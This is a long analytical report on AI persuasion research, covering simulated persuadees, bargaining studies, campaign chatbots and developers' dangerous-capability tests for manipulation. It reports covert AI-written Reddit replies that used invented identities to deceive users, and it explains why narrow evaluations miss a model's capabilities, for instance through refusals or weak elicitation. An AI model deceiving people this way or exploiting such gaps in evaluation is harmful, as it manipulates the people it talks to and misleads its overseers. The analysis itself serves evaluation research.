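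The models also differed in how easily they were persuaded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster. Asked as an outside observer how the poster would react, it predicted that the poster would accept about 20% of the same replies. How often a simulated listener is persuaded can thus depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompt.

Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But replies that brought in new content were more likely to change people's minds, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models.

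Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies relied on emotion alone, so the evidence on emotion is limited. The evidence on credibility comes from replies that combined it with other appeals, and the few that relied on credibility alone did about equally well with people and models.

The low agreement also reflects how hard the task is. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post. Another person might have predicted the poster's reaction badly too, but the study didn't test this.

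Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave models more information about the people they simulated. They asked 391 British adults for their views on three subjects, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated every participant, using that person's background, personality and actual starting view.

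For five of the six models, the average simulated final view did not differ significantly from the participants' average. But the simulated views changed more often than people's did, and in smaller steps. The models also failed to predict which comments a participant had found most convincing, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Participants differed in which comments convinced them most, but each model tended to pick the same comments whoever it was simulating.

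When the models also had to guess the starting views, all six got the final views wrong. Demographic and personality information made no consistent difference. A simulation can therefore match the average change in a group without responding to the arguments that moved the people in it. A persuader trained on such a simulation would learn from the simulation's responses.

### What human readers confirmed about ToMAP

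Han and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. Their persuader had about 3 billion parameters and practised on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which argued back and rated its agreement from 0 to 4 after each turn. Models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the researchers asked about both. If a is agreement with the claim and b is agreement with its opposite, the score is

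S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8.

A persuadee that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25. If the next argument moves both ratings to 2, the score rises to 0.5. The main reward is the rise divided by the largest rise that was possible, here 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33.

To check these ratings, the researchers took 100 conversations, 20 for each of the five possible final attitudes. Human readers inferred the persuadee's final attitude from each transcript, and their answers matched the persuadee's own report 78% of the time. Guessing would have matched 20% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.725, far above the 0.178 on ChangeMyView.

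The two figures measure different things. If a persuadee writes that it now agrees, a careful reader will record that it agrees, even if the reader thinks the argument was terrible. The check shows that the model's ratings fit its words, which matters because the ratings supplied the reward, but not that the arguments would have persuaded the readers. To test that, the researchers would have had to measure the readers' own views before and after reading the arguments, or put people in the persuadee's place.

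Persuaders that succeeded with one model didn't always succeed even with another model. The table shows how many points a persuader built on Qwen2.5-3B added to the persuadee's agreement on a 100-point scale, averaged over three collections of topics. The full ToMAP version of the persuader also lists likely objections and estimates how much the persuadee agrees with each.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training persuadee) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
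|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Full ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

When Microsoft's Phi-4 was the persuadee, ordinary reinforcement learning made this persuader worse than no training, and the full version did about as well as the untrained one. A second persuader, built on Llama 3.2, improved with all three persuadees. Dementaviciute and colleagues similarly found that persuader rankings tended to reverse between an easy and a hard simulated persuadee. If results depend this much on which model is the persuadee, no single model can safely represent people.

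### Customers who stay in the conversation

Real people often end a conversation they don't care about. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

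Among customers who never bought, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones. 22% of real messages showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 40% of simulated ones. In one example, the simulated parent asked about the price at a point where the real parent had written "Busy".

The gap was widest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than it should with real customers.

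Liang Chen also told the simulated customers that they could be bored or impatient. This nearly removed the average error for people who never bought, but it made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too resistant. The model could act uninterested, but it did not reliably do so for the right customers. These results come from one service and rely on classification by language models, although a classifier from a different company found the same pattern.

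Customer-service tests have a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found that the simulated users made the agents' tasks easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the error.

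### Bargaining under the same conditions

*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and models bargain over a house listed at $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment, and each of four small OpenAI models bargained 100 times with a copy of itself under similar instructions.

| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's surplus share | Buyer's rigidity |
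|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 |

Rigidity describes the timing of concessions. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and a sets how quickly the offers change. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32 / |a| turns. In a bargain of T turns, rigidity is 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T), the share of the bargain outside that burst. Human buyers made most of their concessions within about two of five or six turns and otherwise held firm. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer spread its concessions over the whole bargain.

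The prices are stronger evidence than the curves, because the researchers fitted the curves' four parameters to only a handful of offers. Some model sellers also revealed their minimum price early, despite instructions not to. The price gap remained when the two sides could exchange only numbers, so the models' choice of words doesn't explain it.

In other versions, the researchers changed how badly each side needed a deal. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 both when the seller had plenty of interested buyers and when the seller had to sell in a recession. With o4-mini, the seller who had to sell got $235,000, and the one with plenty of buyers got $226,300. No people bargained in these versions, so the study can't show how much better people would have adapted.

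A buyer trained only against sellers like these could learn to hold out for the seller's minimum, because the seller usually gives in. A human seller who expects about $230,000 might find another buyer instead. Liu and colleagues take their trained buyer's success against GPT-5.4 as evidence that its strategies transfer, but GPT-5.4 may behave like the practice seller in ways that people don't.

Even if simulated listeners agreed to the same prices as people, they might not be good substitutes for them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people but bargained differently. An opponent trained to exploit one group's way of bargaining might fail against the other.

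### More varied listeners

One possible remedy is to train against listeners who reason in different ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built simulated courts that follow equations from psychology and economics. In one of these,

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

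The listener updates correctly when α and β both equal 1. Suppose guilt and innocence start equally likely, and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A correct listener ends at odds of 4 to 1 for guilt, or 80%. A listener with β = 0.5 underreacts and ends at 2 to 1, or 67%.

Small models trained to persuade a mix of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on correct listeners, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. Training on a mix makes a persuader less dependent on one kind of listener. But the persuaders never tried to persuade people, so it is unknown whether the mix resembles a human audience.

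### Checking a simulated persuasion test

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out when simulated participants can replace real ones. The model must not have seen the test material in training, because it may do better on that material than on new material. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. Proving this requires human data, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

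Simulated listeners need more than general accuracy to stand in for people. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulated persuasion test could likewise make an argument look effective when it wouldn't persuade people.

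They recommend collecting some human responses to correct the simulation. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a persuader, one that cites experts and one that tells personal stories. Each version talks to 5,000 simulated listeners and 200 real people, and the developer also simulates those 200 people. The invented results are in points of attitude change relative to a control group.

| Version | 5,000 simulated listeners | Simulations of the 200 people | The 200 real people | Corrected estimate |
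|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12 | 11.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Stories | 6 | 6.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

The correction starts from the human result:

corrected estimate = people − λ × (simulations of those people − all simulated listeners).

The weight λ, which depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals, is 1 here. The estimate for experts is 7 − (11.5 − 12) = 7.5. The simulations suggest that these 200 people were half a point harder to persuade than the wider group, so the formula adds half a point.

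The simulation overstated the effect of experts by 4.5 points and understated the effect of stories by 2.5. The developer was comparing these tactics, and the simulation's errors differed between them, so its six-point lead for experts was false. But the human results don't prove that stories work better. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two-point difference between the human groups has a margin of error of about four points.

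Adding simulations does little to shrink that margin. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. At that rate, adding simulations to a sample of 200 people would be like having about 226 people. Halving the margin would take about 800 people per version.

Simulations are more useful for narrowing down a long list. The developer could try 50 versions on simulated listeners and test the best few on people. Small differences in the simulated ranking would mean little, though, and the developer might drop the storytelling version before testing it on people.

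The correction also applies only to the version of the persuader that the developer tested on people. If the developer keeps training the persuader against the same simulated listener, it will cite experts more and more, because this listener overvalues them. The old correction could then be too small, and the developer would need to test the new version on people too.

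## Do experimental results hold in the outside world?

Language models seem to change opinions much less outside experiments than in them, probably because few people engage with them. Campaign chatbots in 2026 US elections got replies from roughly one voter in a hundred. But on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, covert AI accounts did better than nearly all human users. There is less evidence on bargaining. Large companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but that doesn't show how good the deals are.

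### What an experiment supplies

Persuasion experiments remove most of the obstacles that persuaders face elsewhere. Participants have already agreed to talk, whereas a canvasser must first get people to listen. Researchers also pay participants to stay. Participants read long messages, nobody argues the other side, and they give their opinion as soon as the conversation ends. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and adds that volunteers may not hold their views strongly, and that they trust the model by default.

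Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, and a conversation with its chatbot moves opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale. If 1.7% of the voters reply, the average change across the whole target group is

0.017 × 5 = 0.085 points.

If the conversations took place months before the vote and the effect faded as much as it did after the contest with expert persuaders, only about 0.01 points would remain. The calculation also assumes that people who reply to a campaign are as easy to persuade as paid participants. They might be harder to persuade, because some already support the candidate and others reply only to argue.

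Limited reach doesn't fully explain the small effect. In the eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues, 40% of users never discussed the subject. If the whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from the other 60%, the effect among them was 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, perhaps because the covert chatbot presented so little of its argument.

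### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Between September and November 2026, three writers accepted that models persuade people in experiments but doubted that they are nearly as persuasive elsewhere. Tadepalli concludes that the results don't carry over to the outside world. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between the median person and the median professional, and gives more weight to its modest visible effects than to the experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

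Campaigns have come closest to repeating the experiments by using chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns do this, including Democrat Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia. The table shows how many people replied to such texts.

| Who reported the figures | Sent to | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
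| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| One campaign, according to Tadepalli, citing CBS News | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |

The first row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Defend Our Courts, which wanted to elect the liberal judge Chris Taylor, texted voters it had identified as undecided. Taylor won by too wide a margin to tell from the result whether the chatbot helped.

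The second row comes from NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which doesn't fit the company's totals. Both figures could be right if each voter received several texts, or if the company doesn't count replies such as "stop" as conversations. At 10%, the average change in the example above would be 0.5 points instead of 0.085. All these figures come from campaigns or companies that sell the service, and none measures whether anyone's opinion changed.

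We can learn little from the low response about how well the chatbots argue, because most recipients never saw an argument from one. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. Many recipients had also stopped paying attention to all political texts. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said overuse had ruined texting, and that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

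Even voters who replied didn't get the kind of conversation that works best in experiments. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, guides its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In the contest with expert persuaders, models lost about a third of their effect when researchers limited their messages to human length and speed. The Wisconsin chatbot also drew only on material from Defend Our Courts, so it may have had fewer facts to offer than a general-purpose model.

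Voters may also be more suspicious than experimental participants. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos encourages campaigns to say in the opening text that it comes from an AI, and NPR reports that North Dakota and California require this. By contrast, in the contest with expert persuaders, researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

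### No visible effect on the election

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Republicans then lost heavily. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat despite being among the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

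Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, Democrats did better than theirs, by an average of 3.5 points according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*.

But polling errors are a poor measure of persuasion. A gap between polls and results can come from late events or from faulty polls, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Newsweek (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). Morris attributes most of this particular gap to turnout, because pollsters reached a representative set of people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote.

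Morris also has data on people who switched sides. In a mid-October poll, 9% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to back a Democrat for the House. In a survey of people who actually voted, the figure was 7%. If anything, these voters moved slightly towards the Republicans, the party with most of the AI ads, but the difference is within the margin of error.

A realistic effect would also be too small to detect by comparing election results with polls. Suppose that 1.7% of targeted voters reply to a chatbot and one in twenty of those switches party, which is 0.085% of the target group. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.17 points. The typical polling error since 1998 is 2.8 points, about sixteen times as large. And if people changed their minds before the final polls, the polls would already include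 the effect.

The $187 million spent on AI ads was also less than 3% of total ad spending, which passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Other spending could easily have hidden any effect of the AI ads. In Georgia's Senate race, where the polls underestimated the Democrat by almost 10 points, 93% of ad spending in late October favoured Democrats. In Texas, where the polls missed by about 9 points, two-thirds favoured Republicans.

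The $187 million figure is probably too low. An earlier count in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) relied on news reports, on-screen disclaimers and visible signs of AI. A script that a model wrote for human actors could go undetected by all three methods.

Ads also test a different skill than conversations do. An AI-generated video may use a model only to make the pictures, and viewers can't ask it questions. Simon notes that in one large experiment, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. Viewers may distrust AI ads more than participants in experiments distrust a chatbot. FiftyPlusOne cites a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

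Campaigns apparently didn't use persuasive chatbots widely, which makes the missing effect less informative. In a March 2026 survey by the political consultants' professional association (AAPC, 2026), 57% of respondents used AI every day, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half its target of more than 100 by July 2026. After the election, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

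### Influence operations

Tadepalli also considers the record of governments that run covert propaganda, since they have fewer scruples than election campaigns. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. By Tadepalli's account, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

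This is good evidence that those five operations failed to attract an audience. It is weaker evidence about operations today, because the models of early 2024 were far less capable. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and an operation that blends in with ordinary users is harder to detect than one whose accounts reply to each other.

Tadepalli's other example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but it's an impression. Also, a small effect on the few officials who decide export policy would matter more than a large effect on the public.

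### The unauthorized Reddit experiment

Models did much better where people had asked to hear opposing arguments. Researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to write replies for accounts they ran on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile among real users for changing people's minds.

The accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't refuse to take part. Someone who had suffered abuse could have confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

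Unlike participants in a typical laboratory study, the posters weren't paid to read the replies and could ignore any of them, and other users competed for their attention. But they had asked for counterarguments, so the model didn't have to persuade them to listen. The result suggests that the model can persuade people outside paid studies when they are already willing to listen.

Linch also thinks the result suggests that some tests understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the same forum, it reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch describes the gap as more than a standard deviation because, on a bell curve, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the average and the 98th is 2.05.

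Subtracting one percentile from the other makes sense only if both compare the model with the same people on the same measure, and they don't. The contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their own minds. The comparison groups differed too. For example, a model whose replies succeed 10% of the time would rank near the top among users who write quick replies and succeed 2% of the time, but only slightly above the middle among careful writers who succeed 8% of the time.

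The covert accounts could also invent life stories to suit the discussion, which may have helped them persuade people more than any improvement in argument did. Linch thinks the lying makes the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. But without a comparison between honest and dishonest replies, we can't tell from the percentile how much the lies contributed.

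### Negotiating with suppliers

Attention is less of a problem in commercial bargaining, because a supplier that wants a contract has to answer. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, but it gives no prices, savings or rates of agreement for these deals. The companies presumably find the agents useful, but even agents that bargain poorly may be useful if they are cheap enough to negotiate small contracts that employees never had time for.

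Reported savings would not prove that the model negotiates well either. If an agent gets a supplier to lower its price from 100 to 97, an experienced human buyer might still have got 95, or the market price might have fallen to 96 anyway. A small supplier may also give in to a clumsy agent because it depends on Walmart's orders, in which case the savings would come from Walmart's bargaining power rather than the model's skill.

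A company could measure an agent's skill by randomly assigning similar suppliers to the agent or to an employee, then comparing prices, how many deals closed, and how many suppliers renewed a year later. Renewals matter because a supplier who feels cheated can deliver late or leave, and laboratory negotiations usually end with the deal, before this could happen.

Until someone publishes such a trial, the best evidence about bargaining with people comes from experiments, such as those where GPT-5 did well against business students over a price but not over a job offer. Contests between AI agents may be a poor guide to bargaining with people. According to MIT Sloan, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the research on MIT's negotiation competition, warns that different tactics succeed with AI agents than with people. The competition will become more relevant if suppliers start to use their own agents.

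### Skill or access to attention?

For political persuasion, the gap between experiments and everyday life seems to come more from the difficulty of getting people's attention than from a lack of persuasive skill. Both Simon and Tadepalli describe a study from the 2024 and 2025 elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which participants talked with an AI supporting one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political ads typically do. The candidates were real and rival messages were everywhere, but the researchers had still arranged for participants to give the AI their attention.

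Evidence on cost supports the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating text with a model costs almost nothing, so if talking were the expensive part, the model would save much more than a quarter to a half. Most of the remaining cost probably comes from getting people to listen.

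Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes capturing attention, so a model that nobody listens to counts as a less skilled persuader. Tadepalli and Simon treat attention as a separate obstacle. If getting attention is the main barrier, anyone who already has an audience, such as the owner of a popular chatbot, could achieve effects close to those in experiments. An audience wouldn't help much if the skill itself fails outside experiments.

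Some voters turn to chatbots for advice without any campaign prompting them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude for help. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Counting campaign texts or AI ads would miss any such influence.

A campaign could test the two explanations. It would send every voter the same opening text, then randomly assign those who reply to a persuasive chatbot, a trained volunteer, or a chatbot that only explains where and when to vote. A few weeks later, a survey with no visible link to the campaign would ask for their opinions. If the persuasive chatbot moved people about as much as in experiments with a similar delay, the main barrier would be getting people to engage. If it moved them much less, some of the skill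 would not have carried over. The campaign could also have a model write half of the opening texts, to see whether AI is better than people at getting voters' attention.

Such a test is feasible even with few replies. A million texts at a 1.7% response rate would produce 17,000 conversations, or about 5,700 in each group. If one in ten of those people answered the survey and their opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point effect. If the test instead compared everyone who received a text with everyone who didn't, the expected difference would be only 0.085 points, and reducing the margin of error to that size would require about 660,000 survey answers in each group.

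## What can a dangerous-capability evaluation infer from a narrow test?

A narrow test can show that a model can persuade or manipulate people in the setting tested, but it usually can't rule out that ability elsewhere. The main published tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover fraud, a word game, written arguments, public policy, investment and health, but not bargaining. Developers would learn more about untested settings by testing more kinds of harm than by testing more people on the same few subjects.

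### What developers test

OpenAI at first tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. In 2024 it reported four persuasion tests with its o1 model. In one, contractors rated arguments that models had written in the style of the forum ChangeMyView. Another compared short persuasive texts by different models. The other two are games between models. In the versions that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, MakeMePay gives a con artist up to ten turns to get money from a target who holds $100, and MakeMeSay has two models chat for 15 rounds while one tries to make the other say a secret codeword. If the word were "harbour", the persuader might ask about seaside holidays. The persuader wins if its partner says the word first and then can't guess that it was the codeword.

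In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. A capability now qualifies only if (1) it has a plausible route to severe harm, (2) it can be measured, (3) the harm could reach thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, (4) the harm was impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and (5) the harm is either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. The last is a likely candidate, because a changed opinion can change back, though an election result or an emptied bank account is harder to reverse. OpenAI said it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and investigate misuse.

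Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI no longer even listed persuasion among the capabilities it planned to research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

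Harmful manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before release for many manipulation risks, such as influence operations.

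Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in severe harm that wouldn't have occurred without generative AI. The company told Axios that its tests for this risk include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) presents the three-topic study by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the same work. Akbulut and colleagues list what they didn't test, including voice and video, manipulation tailored to vulnerable people, effects on groups, and topics such as mental health and romance. They also didn't test models as tools for writing someone else's propaganda.

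Anthropic published a persuasion benchmark in 2024 on which, according to Linch, Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as people. After OpenAI's 2025 decision, Zvi wrote that similar frameworks at other companies did not cover persuasion, which would include Anthropic's at the time. A company can still test for a risk that its framework doesn't name, so little can be inferred from this about what Anthropic tests today.

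| Test | Who or what is persuaded | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, forum arguments | Nobody; contractors rate the text | A higher rating than human arguments |
| OpenAI, short texts | Nobody; the test compares models' texts | A more persuasive text than another model's |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay | A model | Money handed over |
| OpenAI, MakeMeSay | A model | The codeword, said unknowingly |
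| Google DeepMind, three subjects | People in three countries | Changed beliefs, petitions, money |
| Anthropic, 2024 | People | Changed opinions |

Of the six tests, MakeMePay is the closest to bargaining, but the con artist has nothing to trade and no reservation price. In Google DeepMind's finance task, participants divide an imaginary sum between two funds and never agree on a price with anyone. A model that could persuade small firms to sign ruinous contracts might therefore do well or badly on all six tests.

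European rules don't fill this gap. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also write scenarios for how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) calls the wording on democratic processes abstract and wants the code to name concrete threats, such as vote suppression. The wording is so general that two developers could both follow the code but test quite different things, and neither would have to test bargaining.

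### Why success and failure prove different things

A developer needs only one convincing success to show that a model can manipulate people in at least one setting. But a low score in one setting rules out manipulation in that setting at most, and the developer would have to rule it out in every setting to show that the model can't manipulate people at all.

A low score is less reassuring the more often dangerous models get one. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models could manipulate people dangerously in some setting, and a narrow test flags 40% of them, missing the rest because they refuse the task or would succeed only in other settings. The test also flags 5% of the 800 harmless models by chance.

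| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous models | 80 | 120 |
| 800 harmless models | 40 | 760 |

A flagged model has a 67% chance of being dangerous (80 of 120), up from 20% before the test. A model that isn't flagged still has a 14% chance (120 of 880), only slightly below the original 20%. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, only 20 of the 780 unflagged models would be dangerous, or 2.6%. A negative result can therefore be informative only when the developer has good reason to think that a dangerous model would have succeeded on the test.

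A dangerous model might score low on a test because it refuses to take part. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game. That result shows that its safeguards held against those prompts, but not what it would do if someone got around them. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this problem by testing a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do.

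Another reason is weak elicitation. Someone who wants to manipulate people may spend months improving prompts, adding tools or training the model further, while a developer may have only a few weeks before release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on the model's capability. Its framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available tools, and for further training if the company plans to release the weights. These are good rules, but they apply only to the categories OpenAI tracks, which no longer include persuasion.

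The task can also be unrepresentative. Gemini 3 Pro had little effect in the health study, where the supplements were invented and the information cards were unusually convincing. Its low score reflects these design choices as well as the model's ability.

Google DeepMind puts more weight on a low score than this reasoning supports. Under its framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. The company builds in some protection by setting alert levels below the thresholds, adding tools and computing power during tests, and drawing on outside evaluations and monitoring after release. But an alert level on a persuasion test gives a margin of safety only for abilities the test measures. If a model scores low because it refuses or because the test covers the wrong subject, lowering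 the alert level a little won't help.

A model's success on a narrow test also supports only limited conclusions. A model that persuades another model may not be able to persuade people, and one that persuades paid participants may not hold anyone's attention outside the study. Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm, which no ethical experiment can produce. Even after finding a large effect in the laboratory, evaluators still have to infer who would use the model, on how many people, and with what result.

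### Predicting a fourth domain from three

Suppose a developer tests a model in three domains and finds that it moves opinion by 8, 4 and 1 points. How much should the developer expect it to move opinion in a fourth?

The mean is 4.3 points and the standard deviation between domains is 3.5. A 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result in a new domain 95% of the time, is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

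where s is the standard deviation and k is the number of domains. The 1 under the square root stands for how much a new domain may differ from the average, and 1/k for uncertainty about the average itself. The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the developer knew the true spread between domains. With only three domains the estimate of the spread is very rough, and t rises to 4.30. So the interval is

4.3 ± 4.30 × 3.5 × √(1 + 1/3) = 4.3 ± 17.4,

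or about −13 to +22 points. In the fourth domain, the model could push people strongly away from its position, have no effect, or have nearly three times the largest effect seen so far.

The calculation assumes that the developer drew the domains at random from all relevant domains, that effects across domains follow a normal distribution, and that the three results contain no sampling error. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. Developers choose domains because they seem dangerous or are easy to test, and three results are too few to show the shape of a distribution. An effect of −13 is also hard to believe, because even covert persuasion and weak models rarely backfire that badly. The interval is best read as a warning that we can infer very little about a fourth domain from three.

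Adding participants in the same three domains would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the differences between domains. More participants would make the estimate of each effect more precise, but the calculation already treats the estimates of 8, 4 and 1 as exact.

Testing more domains narrows the interval. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would be −4 to 13 for ten domains and −3 to 12 for thirty. It can't become much narrower than that, because the domains really do differ.

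Data from other models could also narrow the interval. If earlier models tested in many domains had shown that effects typically vary with a standard deviation of 3.5, the developer could use 1.96 in place of 4.30, and three domains would give an interval of about −4 to 12. This works only if the new model's effects vary as much as those of earlier models, but the narrower interval is a good reason for developers to publish results for each domain separately.

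Someone who wants to do harm will look for the domain where the model is most effective. Suppose the true effects across domains have a mean of 4.3 points and a standard deviation of 3.5, and a manipulator can try 20 domains and keep the best. The expected effect in that domain is about 11 points, more than twice the average. A safety decision should depend more on this figure than on the mean.

### The case for narrow tests

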